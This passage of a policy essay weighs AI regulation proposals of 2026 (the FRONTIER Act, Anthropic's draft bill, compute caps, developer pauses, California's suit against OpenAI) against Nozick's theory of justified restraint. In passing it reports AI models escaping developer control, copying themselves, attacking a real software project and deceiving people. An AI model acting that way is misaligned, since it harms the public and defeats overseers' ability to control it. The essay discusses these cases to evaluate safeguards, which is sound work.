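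The order may not require imminence in the ordinary sense, despite its name. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Self-defence requires that the harm be about to happen, but this definition may require only that the risk exist now. On a literal reading, a model with a material chance of killing people three years from now would qualify. A court might read the phrase more narrowly, because otherwise the word "imminent" would add almost nothing.

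For accidents and escapes, the looser reading fits the further-decision test because the test doesn't depend on timing. But the order could also stop a run because officials expect the developer to release the model recklessly later, which would fail the test. The catastrophe exception wouldn't justify such an order at the Act's minimum of 50 injuries, which would be terrible but well short of the moral horror Nozick had in mind.

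### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic called for governments to be able to block dangerous releases (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to involve more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

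Those thresholds are nearly the same as the FRONTIER Act's. The main difference is that under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department couldn't issue an order and would have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

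Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model. He is right that this is one-sided. If a run endangers people without anyone making a further wrong decision, the developer's losses are at most a reason to compensate the developer. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

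Other critics object to the draft's rules for evaluators. The government wouldn't license evaluators or set standards for them, and developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never tighten the rules as AI improved. He does think the draft has good provisions on company security and deals with containment failures better than the FRONTIER Act does.

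Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. The draft is still a company's proposal and is not binding.

The draft would protect developers more than Nozick's test does. Under the draft, a serious danger of accidents would not justify restraint until it became imminent, and it is unclear whether a court could stop a training run, since a run is not a release and not clearly a use. Requiring a judge is easier to defend, because a judge has less to gain than a minister from halting an unpopular company, and because Nozick holds that people are entitled to reliable procedures.

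Neither bill would help much once a run was going wrong. OpenAI's staff needed about two and a half hours to end the September run, even though they could see their own alerts. An official would first have to hear about the problem, and under Anthropic's draft a lawyer would then have to write a petition. A system that could copy itself within minutes would have escaped by then. Outsiders can prevent that only by acting before the run starts, for instance by requiring the developer to show that its isolation and automatic shutdown work.

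### Compute thresholds

The case for a cap on training depends on the claim that runs above the cap are more dangerous than runs below it, so a number that inspectors can easily check is not enough.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a strong reason to doubt this. He wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations. Public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. A cap at 10^26 operations would therefore have allowed most of that year's Claude models. If Mythos 5 was among them, the cap would have allowed the model that attacked a real software project in July.

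The FRONTIER Act has the same problem, because its emergency orders apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Act counts later training as well as the original run, so it may cover some models that a developer would place below the threshold. But the new official in charge of AI security could raise the threshold and would need Congress to lower it. LawAI had warned California's policymakers about this kind of error. A model below the threshold can become dangerous enough that the law should cover it through more efficient training, distillation (in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers), or computing for longer when it is used.

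Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem for long. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year, and would fall below the treaty's limit of 10^24 in just over two and a half years. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research too. Each time the authorities lowered the limit, they would also restrict more weather models, university projects and other runs that threatened nobody.

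Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers use it for thousands of experiments as well as for the final training run, so a company's total supply may be a better guide to its abilities than the size of any one model. That supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate developers according to how much they spend. It also suggests using compute to decide whom to inspect. Inspecting a harmless run wastes a few days of the developer's time, whereas a cap on compute would end the project.

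### Limits that developers set for themselves

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

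Nozick would not object to any of this, because nobody forces Anthropic to wait. Anthropic needn't show that disaster is imminent or probable, just as a man may give up whisky without proving that he would have driven drunk. But the people at risk may gain little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Smaller-scale research and the work of Anthropic's rivals continue in the meantime.

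OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more ambitious proposal on the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

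A law limiting the capability of AI models would limit their strength, so it would fail the further-decision test unless stronger models were also more likely to cause accidents. A contract between developers wouldn't need to pass that test, but it would bind only those who signed, and a developer would do best if its rivals accepted the limit and it didn't. Nozick saw the same problem in agreements to limit small risks, and Rabinowitz thought the problem justified imposing the limits on everyone. If a government imposed a capability limit on OpenAI's rivals, it would be restraining them, even though other companies had invented the rule. A contract to limit capability might also conflict with competition law, under which agreements between rivals to hold back their products are generally suspect.

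The proposal's measure also has problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Kaplan replied that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. His last objection matters most here, because the limit might move work into reinforcement learning, the part of training most likely to do harm without a further wrong decision.

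### Suing after the harm

Two weeks earlier, California had sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

A suit of this kind avoids most of the difficulties of prediction because a border crossing has already occurred, and the court has to decide only whether OpenAI was responsible for it. Even Rothbard allowed force against someone who had already invaded another person's property, though he might have wanted Hugging Face to bring the case. If the court also ordered OpenAI to change how it trains future models, the order would be partly preventive. But it would rest on what the company had done, so forfeiture would partly support it. Walen's version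 of forfeiture requires a serious crime, so losing one civil case wouldn't be enough.

The suit came about four months after the attack. That delay is tolerable when the victim is still in business and the defendant can pay, but a suit would be useless after the worst disasters. Lawsuits can still help prevent a catastrophe if smaller accidents come first and a judgment makes developers more careful. The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable laws, so ordinary negligence claims could presumably continue alongside its audits.

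The verdicts on each limit are:

| Limit | Further-decision test | Imminence | Forfeiture | Catastrophe exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty cap at 10^24 | Right kind of danger, but most runs harmless | Fails | Fails | Its main support |
| FRONTIER Act audits and reports | Pass for accidents and escapes | Fail | Fail | Little needed for so light a burden |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Passes for accidents and escapes | Unclear | No wrongdoing required | Only for harms far above the minimum |
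| Anthropic draft's court order | Passes for accidents and escapes | Passes | No wrongdoing required | Only for harms far above the minimum |
| Anthropic's own delay | No force to justify | No force to justify | No force to justify | No force to justify |
| California's suit | Passes, if OpenAI is responsible | Harm already done | Partial support | Not needed |

### The case against acting in advance

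Montana moved in the opposite direction in 2025, when it passed the first right-to-compute law. Under the law, the state may restrict people's ability to own or use computers for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Lawmakers in New Hampshire, Ohio and other states have proposed similar measures.

Montana's law puts the burden of proof where a libertarian would want it, but unlike Nozick, it doesn't distinguish accidents from later wrongdoing. Preventing a massacre would surely count as a compelling interest in either case. A state cap on all large runs would probably fail the requirement of narrow tailoring, while an order against one run with a record of escapes might survive. The law can't block a federal limit, because federal law overrides state law. It also protects only "lawful purposes", so a developer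 could lose that protection if judges let the legislature make a training run unlawful and then treat it as unprotected.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, defended the general principle in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless critics can make a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. On his view, a government that plans around the worst outcomes will also prevent the best ones, and nobody will notice the loss. For example, if a licensing requirement delays a model that would have found a cure, the patients who die in the meantime will never learn that the cure was possible.

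This argument gained force in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export control law. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, and Anthropic had to switch off both models for all customers to comply. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* reports that Thierer and the Abundance Institute's Neil Chilson condemned this "arbitrary, unexplained" use of power and warned that companies would delay new models if the government could act against them at any time without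 explanation.

Governments can also accuse one another of regulating on speculation. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reports that the president's draft order described California's AI safety law as resting on "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. The same administration later imposed a much harsher restriction on Anthropic.

Thierer's argument is stronger in Nozick's terms. The dominant agency may stop private punishers because their procedures are unreliable, but Nozick also thinks people may defend themselves against unreliable procedures that others apply to them (pp. 101–102). If officials can't tell a dangerous run from a harmless one, a licensing office is doing something like reading tea leaves, and the developer has grounds for complaint. The FRONTIER Act partly meets this objection. It would require reasons, time limits and a hearing,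 and would forbid federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk through any other process. But they might still act on other grounds, such as national security.

*Foom Liability* (2023), by the economist Robin Hanson, offers opponents of advance limits an alternative. It proposes that developers pay for the harm their systems do, even if they weren't careless, and carry insurance for it. Damages would be multiplied by a fixed factor for each warning sign that contributed to the harm, such as the system improving itself, deceiving people or stealing property. If the factor were three, an accident that cost $10 million and involved four warning signs would cost its developer $810 million. This would give developers a strong reason to avoid small accidents that resembled the beginning of a large one, without requiring officials to make predictions.

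Hanson also doubts that the catastrophe will happen. He argues that the most feared scenario, in which one system improves itself so fast that nobody can stop it, requires many separate things to go wrong without its owners noticing. *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023) suggests that people fear AI partly because it may replace them with descendants who don't share their values. Earlier generations could have said the same about us, and might well have forbidden the changes that produced us if they had been able to.

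This is a good reply to someone who wants to stop AI because the future will be strange, but not to someone who fears being killed, since our ancestors had a right not to be murdered even if they had no right to descendants who agreed with them. Liability is a more serious alternative. It would probably have punished the July attack heavily, and it leaves developers free until something goes wrong. But it works only if the first serious accident is small enough to pay for, and, as Nozick noticed, requiring insurance is partly a prohibition. If insurers refused to cover a training run, Hanson's rule would stop it before it had harmed anyone.
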